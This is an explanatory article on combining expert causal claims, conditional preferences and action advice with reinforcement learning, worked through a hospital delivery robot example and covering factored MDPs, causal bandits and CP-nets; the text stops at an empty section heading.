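# Combining expert statements about causes and preferences with trial-and-error learning

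## Learning from being told and learning from trying

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program tries something, observes what follows and receives a number that grades the result. Over many attempts, it learns to favor the actions that earned higher numbers. People learn this way too, but they also learn from being told. A nurse can warn a new colleague about a slippery corridor, so the colleague doesn't have to learn by falling. Since the late 1950s, researchers have tried to build machines that can also learn from being told. Can a learner combine what an expert says with what it finds out by trying, so that each can correct the other? And why is this so hard when the learner is a neural network, whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights, that nobody can edit the way they would edit a sentence?

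### How a learner improves by trial

For example, a robot that delivers medicine on a hospital ward might choose, for each delivery, between a fast route past the beds and a quiet route around them. Five yes-or-no facts describe its situation when it chooses, namely whether the corridor is crowded, the floor is wet, the patient is asleep, the battery is low and the parcel is heavy. Each combination of answers is a *state*, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. The choice of route is the *action*. After the delivery, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the outcome was, and enters a new state. The robot's rule for choosing a route in each state is its *policy*.

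A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, since a delivery can go well and still leave the battery too low for the one after it. Many methods therefore estimate *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. As Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the Q-values of the best policy satisfy Bellman's equation:

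Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E stands for the average over the states that might come next. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. To solve the equation directly the robot would need to know how likely each next state is, and it does not. Q-learning, a standard method, uses experience instead. After every delivery the robot makes a Bellman update:

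Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate based on this delivery and the robot's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the update corrects.

Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot values the fast route at 5 and the quiet route at 4.5. It takes the fast route, slips and receives a reward of −10. The best Q-value in the next state is 4, so with γ = 0.9 the value implied by this delivery is −10 + 0.9 × 4 = −6.4. That is 11.4 below the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate falls by 1.14, to 3.86, and the robot now prefers the quiet route. That preference may be right, or the slip may have been bad luck, but a robot that always takes the action with the higher Q-value may never go back to check. Learners therefore *explore*, for instance by choosing at random in a small share of cases,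 although on a ward this leads to some avoidable falls.

### Why trial alone is slow

In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a separate number for each pairing of state and route, 64 in all, and each delivery updates one of them. If the chance of a slip in one pairing is 1 in 20, the robot needs an average of 20 deliveries in that pairing to see its first slip. If every pairing had the same risk, it would take 1,280 deliveries to produce an average of one slip in each, and one slip is too few to estimate a risk well. Each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of pairings. Learning is even slower when reward is *sparse*, meaning that nearly every action earns zero and the learner gets feedback only when it reaches a goal.

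According to *Learning to Play* (2026), *model-free* methods, which learn values or policies without a model of how the world responds to actions, must sample many states before their values come close to the true ones. Methods that plan with a model need fewer samples. This difference is one reason to expect experts to help, since they often know part of the model already.

Atari 100k, a common video game test, allows a learner 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about 1.85 hours of real-time play per game according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Within that limit, the best of the methods compared in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) averaged about a sixth of the human score on two games, with 1,204.5 points against 7,128 on Alien and 291.9 against 1,720 on Amidar. These are hard cases, and learners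 with the same limit beat people on some of the other games.

In *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. Two standard learning algorithms, not tuned to any particular game, then trained on the same games. At least one algorithm reached the human average on six of the eight games, after 1 million steps on one and 81 million on another. The people had presumably seen games before, and they already knew a good deal about falling, walls and things to avoid. Expert statements can give a learner some of this knowledge before it starts training.

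### Three kinds of expert statement

The expert on the ward might begin with how the world works: "Slipping depends only on whether the floor is wet and which route you take." This is a *causal claim*, a statement that one variable does or does not affect another. The word "only" rules out crowding, sleep, battery and parcel weight as causes of a slip. The expert has not said how often the robot will slip, or whether slipping matters.

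The expert might also say, "A quiet delivery is better than a fast one if the patient is asleep, and a fast one is better if the patient is awake, other things being equal." This is a *conditional preference*. It concerns the reward function, which grades outcomes with numbers and which someone has to write before the robot can learn anything. "Other things being equal" limits the preference to pairs of deliveries that are alike in every other respect. The expert hasn't said whether a quiet delivery that ends in a fall is better than a fast one that doesn't, or how much better quiet is.

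Or she might tell the robot what to do: "Don't take the fast route when the floor is wet." This is *action advice*, which applies directly to the policy. The robot can follow it at once without knowing the reason, but then it cannot tell when the reason no longer applies.

Researchers use the word "advice" more loosely than this. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, apply it to any teaching signal that a person can give without performing the task, including praise and correction. They sort advice mainly by whether the teacher gives it in general terms beforehand or in response to a particular situation. What the advice is about also matters. Sumers, Hawkins and Ho (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions, which carry information about the policy, with descriptions, which carry information about the reward function. In their mathematical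 model, instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy, and descriptions when it will have to act on its own. For example, a nurse who supervises a single round can say "quiet route, please", but a robot that will run unattended for a month gets more from the preference behind the request. Their comparison leaves out causal claims, which don't give a learner an action or a goal until it combines them with a reward.

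### The Advice Taker and the five steps

The idea of a machine that learns from being told is almost as old as artificial intelligence research. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker. People would improve its behavior by telling it about its surroundings and what they wanted from it, and they would need to know little about its inner workings. McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as a person does. He held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it for itself.

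McCarthy distinguished commands from declarative sentences, which describe a situation. A machine can carry out commands faster and needs no previous knowledge to do so. With declarative sentences, the machine can draw logical conclusions and combine them with what it already knows, and the order of the sentences matters less. For example, the robot can use the ward expert's causal claim to deduce that a heavy parcel is no reason to expect a slip, although the expert never mentioned parcels.

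*Programs with Common Sense* also describes an early version of a problem with neural networks. McCarthy objected to having a machine try arbitrary behaviors, coded as "nerve nets" or low-level programs, and keep whatever works. He argued that useful behaviors are extremely rare among the possible ones, and that a small change a person can state in abstract terms has no simple counterpart in the code. He compared such a search to randomly altering an animal's blueprint, which mostly yields a wart or parts that don't meet. The robot's table of Q-values partly avoids this problem. A programmer can apply "don't take the fast route when the floor is wet" by lowering the 16 entries for that route on a wet floor. A neural network has no such entries. The same weights contribute to the values of many states, so a change that corrects 16 values will usually disturb others. This makes it harder to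 build AI systems that people can advise, a goal the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued for.

Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues turned McCarthy's proposal into a general procedure, and built an advice-taking program that played cards. Najar and Chetouani summarize the procedure in five steps, which the ward expert's preference can illustrate:

1. *Request* or receive the advice. The expert states the preference.
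2. *Interpret* it, by converting it into an internal representation. The robot stores two rules: if asleep, quiet over fast; if awake, fast over quiet.
3. *Make it usable.* A ranking is not yet a reward, so the robot must turn the rules into a constraint on numbers, such as a higher reward for quiet deliveries whenever the patient is asleep.
4. *Integrate* it with existing knowledge. If the reward function already contains a bonus for speed on every delivery, the two may conflict.
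5. *Judge* its value, by comparing it with what happens on later deliveries.

*Automated Advice Taking*, a course page from Cardiff University, adds that a system can repeat the steps, and that new knowledge may introduce redundancy and contradictions. Repeating the steps allows for trial and error, because a robot that acts on advice soon produces evidence about whether the advice works.

### Linking words to states

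To interpret a statement that uses the word "asleep", the robot needs a way to tell which states the word is true of. Researchers call this link between words and states *grounding*. In the ward example, grounding takes almost no work because "patient asleep" is one of the five facts. A robot that has only a camera image would have to work out from the pixels whether the patient is asleep, and a mistake there would make it misapply a correct statement.

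Usually, a programmer fixes the meaning of each signal by hand. Najar and Chetouani point out that this requires programming skill for every new task and prevents teachers from using their own words or gestures. Alternatively, the system can learn the meanings from examples that people have labeled, from demonstrations paired with commands, or from the rewards it receives after acting on a guess.

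One method that they describe works backward from what the learner already knows. If i is an unfamiliar signal, the learner estimates the action it stands for by averaging its own policy over the states in which it has met the signal:

Pr(a | i) = Σₛ Pr(a | s) · Pr(s | i)

Suppose a nurse has said "softly" to a robot ten times. In eight of those cases the robot's policy already favored the quiet route, and in the other two it favored the fast one. The robot then takes "softly" to mean the quiet route with probability 0.8, and can try that interpretation in states where it has no settled policy. The weakness of this method is that a robot with a bad policy will learn the wrong meanings.

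### Bayes' rule

Experts make mistakes, and a short run of trials can mislead. Bayes' rule puts both kinds of evidence on one scale. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability the learner assigns to a claim divided by the probability it assigns to the claim's negation, before it sees a piece of evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after it sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

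Suppose the expert claims that a wet floor makes the fast route dangerous. The chance of a slip on a wet-floor delivery by that route is 30% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false, and the robot starts at even odds. If the expert is four times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, her statement raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A slip on the next wet-floor delivery multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.1 = 3, which gives 12 to 1, or 92%. If the robot instead makes five wet-floor deliveries without slipping, each multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, which brings them from 4 to 1 down to about 1.14 to 1, or 53%, close to the starting point. The expert's statement still multiplies the odds by 4, and without it the same five deliveries would have left the robot at 22%. This calculation assumes that she did not form her opinion by watching those same deliveries.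 If she did, the robot would be counting them twice.

Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single probability cannot express ignorance. An expert who has no idea and an expert who has seen the claim hold in 50 of 100 cases would both have to answer 0.5. They therefore record uncertainty as a separate quantity. A Bayesian learner can get a similar effect by using a probability distribution over possible slip rates, wide for the first expert and narrow for the second.

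### What "faster learning" can mean

The claim that expert statements speed up learning can mean that a learner needs fewer trials to reach a given level of performance, which is called *sample efficiency*. It can also mean that the learner loses less reward to mistakes during training. Researchers measure this as *cumulative regret*, the reward lost on each trial compared with the best possible choice, added up over all trials. Or it can mean that the policy is better at the end of training, for which Murphy uses *simple regret*, the loss at the last step alone.

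Learning the best final policy can conflict with avoiding accidents during training. If only the final policy matters, the robot should take the wet fast route as often as it needs to measure the danger, and accept the falls. Advice to avoid that route prevents falls from the first day, but if the ward later lays non-slip flooring, a robot that still follows the advice will never learn that the route is safer. The length of training also matters. Given endless trials of every action in every state, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, Q-learning on a table of 64 entries converges to the right values without an expert. In such a simple case, good expert statements save time and prevent accidents, but they improve the final policy only when training has to stop early.

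Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, found that good advice raised expected reward by a statistically significant amount, no matter when in training the learner received it. Dagenais and David report that even uncertain opinions led to higher rewards, more efficient exploration and a better policy. They tested this on a small grid representing a frozen lake, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In a task like that, a learner on its own gets no signal until it reaches the goal by chance, so a hint about where to go can help more than it would in most tasks.

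## How a causal claim reduces the number of trials needed

The ward expert claims that slipping depends only on the route and whether the floor is wet. Although this claim contains no numbers, it can eliminate more than nine tenths of the trials the robot would otherwise need to learn how risky each route is.

### From 64 slip rates to 4

Without the claim, the robot must allow that every fact about its situation might matter. It must estimate a separate chance of slipping for each of the 64 combinations of state and route, and it can't use slips with heavy parcels to estimate the chance of slipping with light ones. If 25 deliveries are enough to estimate one slip rate, the robot needs 64 × 25 = 1,600 deliveries, assuming all the combinations come up equally often.

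The claim rules out the other four facts as causes, and each exclusion halves the list. If crowding has no effect, the robot can merge each crowded combination with the uncrowded one that matches it in every other respect, which leaves 32 slip rates. Ruling out sleep leaves 16, ruling out the battery leaves 8, and ruling out parcel weight leaves 4, one for each pairing of wet or dry floor with fast or quiet route. In symbols:

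P(slip | crowded, wet, asleep, battery, parcel, route) = P(slip | wet, route)

Here P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The robot now needs 4 × 25 = 100 deliveries. Alternatively, it could still make 1,600 deliveries and estimate each of the four rates from 400 of them. For a true rate of 10%, that would cut the typical error from 6 percentage points to 1.5.

Researchers draw such claims as a *causal diagram*, a graph without loops whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In the robot's diagram, arrows run from "wet floor" and "route" to "slip", so those two variables are the *parents* of "slip". The robot needs fewer trials because of the arrows that the expert left out. If she had said only that wet floors cause slips, she would have drawn one arrow without ruling out any other causes, and the robot would still have 64 rates to estimate.

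In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee treat the diagram as the learner's compact picture of an environment it does not fully know. Each added fact doubles the number of states, a problem the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Bareinboim and his colleagues argue that learning is still feasible because most real systems consist of largely independent parts.

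### Factored decision processes

To plan ahead, the robot also has to predict its next state. Each of the 64 combinations has 32 possible next states, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the robot has to learn 31 probabilities per combination, or 64 × 31 = 1,984 in all. Suppose an expert names the parents of each of the five facts, and no fact has more than two. The next battery level, for example, might depend only on the present level and the route. Each fact then needs at most four probabilities, so the robot has to learn at most 20 in all.

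A decision process with this structure is called *factored*. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, define it as follows. Let x be the current state and action together, let s′[1], …, s′[m] be the m variables that make up the next state, and let x[pa(i)] be the values in x of the parents of variable i. The process is factored if

P(s′ | x) = P₁(s′[1] | x[pa(1)]) × … × Pₘ(s′[m] | x[pa(m)])

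The reward must also be a sum of parts that each depend on a few variables, and the learner must observe each part separately.

Their example is a production line in which, over a single time step, each machine can be influenced only by its direct neighbors. A learner that knows nothing of this structure faces a hard limit. Any algorithm designed to work on every decision process will, on some of them, have a cumulative regret of at least the order of √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of time steps. For a factored process in which all variables are alike, Osband and Van Roy proved that expected regret is at most

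15 m τ √( J K T log(2mJT) ), with J = K^ζ

K is the number of values each variable can take, ζ (zeta) is the number of parents each variable has, and τ (tau) is the number of steps in an episode, after which the process starts again. J is the number of combinations of parent values, which determines the size of one variable's table. The bound does not depend on the number of states. A line of 20 machines with three settings each has about 3.5 billion states, and the square root of that is about 59,000. If each machine has three parents, the corresponding factor in the bound, m√(JK), is 180.

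Regret grows with √T, so the average loss per step shrinks as 1/√T, and the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss is roughly proportional to J. When variables have two values, ruling out one parent for every variable halves J, just as each "no effect" statement halved the robot's list of slip rates. However, the bound is loose for small problems. For the ward robot, m√(JK) is about 14 while √(SA) is only 8, so the bound guarantees no improvement even though the robot's tables are far smaller.

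In *posterior sampling*, one of the two algorithms they analyze, the learner starts each episode by drawing one complete set of probabilities from those it still considers plausible. It works out the best policy for that set, follows it until the episode ends and then updates its beliefs. The learner must know the diagram beforehand. The diagram saves trials but may not save much computation, because working out the best policy can take exponentially long even for a factored process with a short description. The regret bound does not include that time.

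### When there are too many actions

These savings depend on each action having local effects. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Prior Causal Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2022) points out that a change in a patient's diet or exercise can affect the whole body, and that every feature of a marketing email can affect whether the customer buys. In the paper's setting, actions affect the next state and the reward only through a few key variables, such as the customer's interest in the product. If an email has N features with k possible values each, there are A = kᴺ actions. If there are n key variables with k values each, they have only Z = kⁿ combinations, which is much smaller than A when n is smaller than N.

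Their algorithm learns a value q(s, z) for each state s and each combination z of key-variable values, and gets the value of an action by averaging:

Q(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, a) · q(s, z)

P(z | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to z. An email that nobody has ever sent gets its value from emails that produced similar levels of interest. The upper bound on regret does not contain A. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is of the order of HS√(ZT), where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the state also splits into m variables, the bound still does not contain A and becomes H Σᵢ √(Sᵢ Jᵢ Z T), where Sᵢ is the number of values of variable i and Jᵢ is the number of combinations of its parents' values.

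The best possible guarantee without causal knowledge is of the order of √(HSAT). HS√(ZT) is smaller than this only when A is greater than H × S × Z, a stricter condition than A being greater than Z. In practice the algorithms can do better than their guarantees. An earlier version of the paper, Lu, Meisami and Tewari (2021), *Causal Markov Decision Processes*, includes simulations in which Z was 8 and the number of actions rose from 27 to 343. After 5,000 episodes, the two causal algorithms had about the same regret for every number of actions. The two non-causal algorithms did worse throughout, and their regret rose as actions were added.

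However, the learner has to be given P(z | s, a), and an expert's claim that "emails affect purchases only through interest" does not provide it. Someone must already have measured how much interest each kind of email produces.

### Learning about actions without taking them

In the examples so far, a causal claim shortens the list of things to learn. It can also let one trial count as evidence about several actions. This is clearest in a *bandit*, a decision problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and no choice changes the conditions of later rounds.

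*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) describes a farmer who knows that her crop depends only on temperature, one soil nutrient and moisture. She can control at most one of them each season. The general problem has N variables X₁, …, X_N and a reward Y, each equal to 0 or 1. In each round the learner fixes at most one variable, then observes all the variables and the reward.

A farmer who ignored the diagram would have to test heating, shading, irrigation and the rest separately. With the diagram, she can learn from seasons in which she does nothing. If a season happens to be warm and wet, its harvest is evidence about "make it warm" and also about "keep it wet". This works because the variables are independent of each other and nothing else links them to the crop, so naturally warm seasons give the same distribution of harvests as artificially heated ones:

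P(Y | do(Xᵢ = j)) = P(Y | Xᵢ = j)

The expression do(Xᵢ = j) means that the learner itself sets Xᵢ to j. The algorithm only observes for the first half of its T rounds, then spends the second half on interventions that produce naturally rare values, such as keeping the soil dry in a rainy region.

How much this saves depends on how many such interventions there are. Let qᵢ be the probability that Xᵢ equals 1 when the learner leaves it alone, and let q stand for the whole list of these probabilities. For a number τ between 2 and N, call a variable unbalanced if the rarer of its two values has a probability below 1/τ. Then m(q) is the smallest τ for which there are at most τ unbalanced variables. It equals 2 if every variable behaves like a fair coin, and N if none of them ever takes the value 1 without intervention. Writing m for m(q), Lattimore and colleagues proved that simple regret, the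 shortfall of the action finally chosen, is at most of the order of

√( (m/T) · log(NT/m) )

Standard algorithms, which must explore every intervention, have a simple regret of at least order √(N/T). Suppose there are 50 variables, of which three are always 0 unless the learner intervenes and the other 47 are fair coin flips. Then m is 3, and the learner needs about 17 times fewer rounds (50/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

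In simulations, the regret of the causal algorithms rose with m. When m came close to N, they did worse than a standard algorithm that drops unpromising actions as it goes, because the causal algorithms ignore rewards when choosing what to try next. The independence assumption is also strong. If cloudy weather makes a season both cooler and wetter, naturally warm seasons will tend to be dry, and the farmer could mistake an effect of dryness for an effect of warmth. Lattimore and colleagues give a second algorithm that corrects for such links. It has a similar bound, but like the email algorithm, it needs probabilities as well as a diagram, specifically the distribution of the reward's parents under each action.

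### Recombining recorded deliveries

A learner can also use independence to create new training data, a method called *counterfactual data augmentation*. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) observe in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* that few parts of a system are always independent. In billiards, any ball can hit any other, so a diagram for the whole game would have arrows between all of them. But at most moments the balls are too far apart to interact, and a simpler diagram is accurate until they collide.

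The ward has the same feature. The fast route runs past the beds and can wake the patient. Suppose the quiet route is so far from the beds that neither the robot's passing nor a fall can wake anyone. As long as the robot takes the quiet route, the floor and the slip form one part of the record, and the patient's sleep before and after the delivery forms another. The robot can then swap the patient's part between two quiet-route deliveries:

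| Delivery | Floor | Slip | Patient before | Patient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded | wet | yes | asleep | asleep |
| B, recorded | dry | no | awake | asleep |
| C, floor from A and patient from B | wet | yes | awake | asleep |
| D, floor from B and patient from A | dry | no | asleep | asleep |

The other facts stay with the floor, provided that they don't affect the patient's sleep either. Deliveries C and D never took place, but both could have. The method could not reuse the patient part of a fast-route delivery that woke the patient, because the route caused the waking. It also rejects a recombination if its parts would interact in the new arrangement, as when two billiard balls end up touching. To learn Q-values from C and D, the robot needs to know the reward function so that it can calculate the reward each delivery would have earned.

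With n records and c independent parts there are nᶜ combinations. Ten quiet-route deliveries with two parts give 100, of which 90 are new. The new records add no evidence about slipping, because they reuse the same ten floors and outcomes. They do help a learner that treats each full state as a separate case, because it would otherwise have to wait for a wet floor and a wakeful patient to occur together. Because the method changes only the data, it works with any learner that can use recorded experience, including a neural network. Pitis and colleagues report significant gains in sample efficiency. They inferred from data which parts were independent at each moment, but an expert could supply that information instead.

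### What changes with a deep network

A deep neural network has no table to shorten, and its shared parameters already carry over what it learns in one state to others. The obvious way to build in the claim that parcel weight doesn't matter is to remove parcel weight from the network's inputs.

Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, tested this idea in tasks where the past matters as well as the present. The usual solution is to give the network every variable from a window of recent time steps. Xu and colleagues instead use a causal diagram with arrows across time to find a smallest set of these values that is enough for the best policy. For their main experiment, they generated random diagrams with ten variables per time step, in which a variable could depend on values up to 5 steps earlier in some tasks and up to 10 in others. The learner received the true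 diagram. Episodes lasted 25 or 30 steps, which made four settings, and training ran for 500,000 episodes. The reported rewards are averages over 18 instances.

In three of the four settings, networks that received only the smallest sufficient set earned less than networks that received the whole window of 60 or 110 values. The smaller set loses nothing in theory, but the networks that received it fitted their early samples too closely and adapted badly to later ones. Xu and colleagues explain that redundant variables contain extra clues, which help a network estimate values from limited data.

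A method called MOSE starts with the whole window and learns to score each value by its relevance, replacing low-scoring values with zero. It beat both the full window and the smallest set in all four settings. Causal MOSE, a version that also uses the diagram, always keeps the variables in the smallest set and learns which of the others to keep. It did best of all, which may be in part because MOSE on its own increasingly discarded variables that belonged to the smallest set. But Causal MOSE also makes an additional training update on each batch, using only the diagram's variables, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. In a harder test with nonlinear effects, the gaps between MOSE, the window and the smallest set were small.

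The arithmetic of the 64 slip rates therefore does not apply to deep networks. A causal claim can still help them, but in these experiments it helped by identifying inputs that the network must keep. Deleting all the other inputs usually worsened the results.

### Where the diagram comes from

All these savings assume that the learner starts with a diagram. If it has to infer the diagram from its own trials, the trials it uses for that reduce the saving. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, note that inferring a complete diagram can be impractical, and that some arrows may not hold in the next environment, such as a different patient. Xu and colleagues regard inferring diagrams over time as an open problem in reinforcement learning. Many standard statistical tests assume independent samples, whereas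 a learner's data are correlated over time and depend on the policy it was following.

Experts seldom know the whole causal diagram. A physician, for example, can easily list some causes of high blood pressure without claiming that the list is complete. Mutti and colleagues propose an algorithm that accepts such a partial list. It considers every diagram that contains the expert's arrows and keeps the number of parents per variable within a set limit. In each episode, it samples one of these diagrams and a set of probabilities to go with it, then follows the best policy for that combination.

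For the ward robot, slipping has six candidate causes (the five facts and the route), so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of parents. If an expert names two of the parents, 2⁴ = 16 possible sets remain. In general, the part of the regret that comes from not knowing the diagram is of the order of √(K/2^η), where K is the number of episodes and η (eta) is the number of parents the expert has named for every variable. Each additional parent named for every variable divides that part by √2. The learner still has to estimate the probabilities, and the expert's arrows do not make that easier.

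When two parents were named for each variable, the algorithm did almost as well on randomly generated problems as one that knew the complete diagram. In a simulation of a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, it found a good policy within 400 episodes, while a version without causal knowledge was still losing reward at a steady rate. The causal diagrams it produces along the way are less reliable. Given enough episodes, and if every true arrow matters for reward, they will very probably include all the true arrows, but the algorithm cannot easily remove the false ones.

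### A missing arrow costs more than a needless one

A needless arrow in the robot's diagram wastes trials. If the diagram wrongly includes the battery as a cause of slipping, the robot has to estimate eight slip rates instead of four. At 25 deliveries per rate, it needs 200 deliveries instead of 100. After that, its estimates are as good as they would have been without the mistake. Each further needless arrow doubles the number of deliveries again, so with four needless arrows the robot is back to 1,600.

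A missing arrow can cause errors that no number of trials will correct. Suppose parcel weight does matter, and on a wet floor the fast route leads to a slip in 10% of deliveries with a light parcel and 40% with a heavy one. Half the parcels are heavy. A robot that trusts the expert's "only" pools all the deliveries and estimates a 25% risk of slipping, which is the correct average but not the risk for either kind of parcel. If the fast route earns 2 points for speed, a slip loses 10 and the quiet route earns 0, the robot values the fast route at 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and never takes it on a wet floor. With light parcels, the fast route is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Since half the parcels are light, the robot loses an average of half a point per wet-floor delivery as long as it relies on the claim.

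Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the right choice between two actions depends on a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The right choice earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. A learner that sees the variable can always earn 1. If the diagram leaves the variable out, the learner can earn at most the larger of p and 1 − p on average, which is 0.5 when both values are equally likely.

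The harm from a false claim that leaves out an effect depends on the size of that effect, and when trials are scarce the claim can even help. If heavy parcels raised the slip rate only from 10% to 12%, pooling them with light ones would put each estimate off by one percentage point, while splitting the data would roughly double the variance of each estimate. The pooled estimate would be more accurate until the robot had made nearly 1,000 wet-floor deliveries by the fast route, after which separate estimates would be more accurate.

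For strong effects, it is safer not to treat an expert's silence about a variable as a statement that it has no effect. The partial-diagram algorithm does this by taking the expert's arrows as certain and leaving every other arrow open. Causal MOSE does something similar by letting the network keep inputs that the diagram does not require. Both save fewer trials than they could by relying on a correct statement that only the listed variables matter. Xu and colleagues gave their learners only true diagrams, and Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of mistaken ones to future work, so neither paper measures how much this caution helps when the expert is wrong.

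## What a conditional preference tells a learner about reward

A good causal diagram helps the ward robot learn how likely each route is to end in a slip, but not how bad a slip is or whether a quiet delivery is worth a longer trip. The expert's conditional preference, which favors quiet deliveries for sleeping patients and fast ones for patients who are awake, gives the robot part of this information by ranking some outcomes. But a reward function has to give every outcome a number, and many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking.

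### Preferences with other things equal

Researchers call a preference with the proviso "other things being equal" a *ceteris paribus* preference, from the Latin for that phrase. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it formally. Let u be the condition, x and x′ two values of a variable, and y the values of all the other variables. Then "x is better than x′ when u holds" means

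u x y ≻ u x′ y, for every y

where ≻ stands for "is better than". Using the same y on both sides expresses the proviso.

A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, collects such statements in a graph. For each variable, the expert names its parents, the variables that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the variable's values for every combination of parent values. An arrow from "sleep" to "manner" means that the better manner of delivery depends on whether the patient is asleep. Unlike an arrow in a causal diagram, it does not indicate causation.

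Suppose three variables describe a delivery's outcome, and the expert adds that a sleeping patient is better than a waking one and that no fall is better than a fall:

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | none | asleep ≻ awake |
| Manner | sleep | if asleep, quiet ≻ fast; if awake, fast ≻ quiet |
| Fall | none | no fall ≻ fall |

An *improving flip* changes one variable to a value that the table ranks higher and leaves the rest alone. A *worsening flip* does the reverse. One outcome is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads up to it. Starting from a quiet delivery to a patient who is awake, the robot can flip the manner to fast, then the patient to asleep, then the manner back to quiet. This puts four combinations in a single line:

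asleep and quiet ≻ asleep and fast ≻ awake and fast ≻ awake and quiet

Counting falls as part of the outcome, there are eight outcomes and 28 pairs. Chains of flips rank 22 pairs and leave six unranked. For example, they don't rank a quiet delivery that ends in a fall against a fast one that doesn't, when the patient is asleep both times. An order that leaves some pairs unranked is called a *partial order*.

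The format also commits the expert to things she may not have meant. The line above ranks a delivery made in the wrong manner to a sleeping patient over one made in the right manner to a patient who is awake, because in a CP-net, breaking a preference about a parent is always worse than breaking one about its child. The expert also cannot be indifferent to sleep. If asleep and awake were equally good with everything else equal, the two fast deliveries would tie and so would the two quiet ones. The line would then become a loop, with a quiet delivery to a sleeping patient ranked better than itself. If she meant sleep only as a condition, she should leave its row blank, and the robot will then compare only deliveries with the same state of sleep.

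### Finding the best outcome and comparing two

The best outcome is easy to find in an *acyclic* net, one whose arrows never form a loop. The program gives each variable without parents its best value, then moves down the arrows and picks the best value for each child given its parents' values. The time this takes is proportional to the number of variables. The same method works when the situation fixes some of the values. For example, if the patient is awake, the best remaining outcome is a fast delivery without a fall.

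Comparing two given outcomes is harder, because the program has to search for a chain of flips, and a variable may have to change back and forth along the way, as the manner of delivery did above. For variables with two values, the difficulty depends on the shape of the net:

| Shape of the net | Time to compare two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tree (at most one parent per variable) | grows with the square of the number of variables |
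| No loops even if arrow directions are ignored | polynomial, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Loops allowed | PSPACE-complete |

No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. The first three results come from Boutilier and colleagues, and the last from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that the problem is hard even without complicated tables, since three parents per variable are enough.

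A program that only needs to list outcomes in some acceptable order can avoid the hard question. For any two outcomes in an acyclic net, it can quickly find at least one order that doesn't contradict the statements. Boutilier and colleagues show that it can sort a whole set of outcomes this way.

*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives algorithms that reconstruct an expert's conditional preference network from her choices between outcomes that differ in one variable, so she doesn't have to draw it herself. One of the algorithms, for tree-shaped networks, can tolerate some wrong answers.

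### Why a ranking doesn't settle the choice

Suppose the patient is asleep and the quiet route fails to deliver one time in five because a door is sometimes locked. The fast route always delivers. A quiet delivery is worth 1 and a failed delivery is worth 0. If a fast delivery is worth 0.7, the quiet route is better, since its average value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If a fast delivery is worth 0.9, the fast route is better. Both sets of values are consistent with the expert's statement that a quiet delivery is better than a fast one, so her statement isn't enough to determine which route is better.

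The values 0 and 1 only set the scale, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The robot still needs the value of a fast delivery, which lies between them. It could ask the expert how often the quiet route would have to fail before she preferred the fast one. If she said 30%, a fast delivery would be worth 0.7.

Boutilier and colleagues deliberately set aside uncertainty and sequences of decisions, both of which a reinforcement learner has to deal with. Sequences cause the same problem as failures. If the robot has time for either one quiet delivery or two fast ones, it can't use a ranking of single deliveries to choose between them. Action advice such as "take the quiet route when the patient is asleep" would settle both cases, but the robot wouldn't know when to stop following it.

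### Numerical utilities that respect the statements

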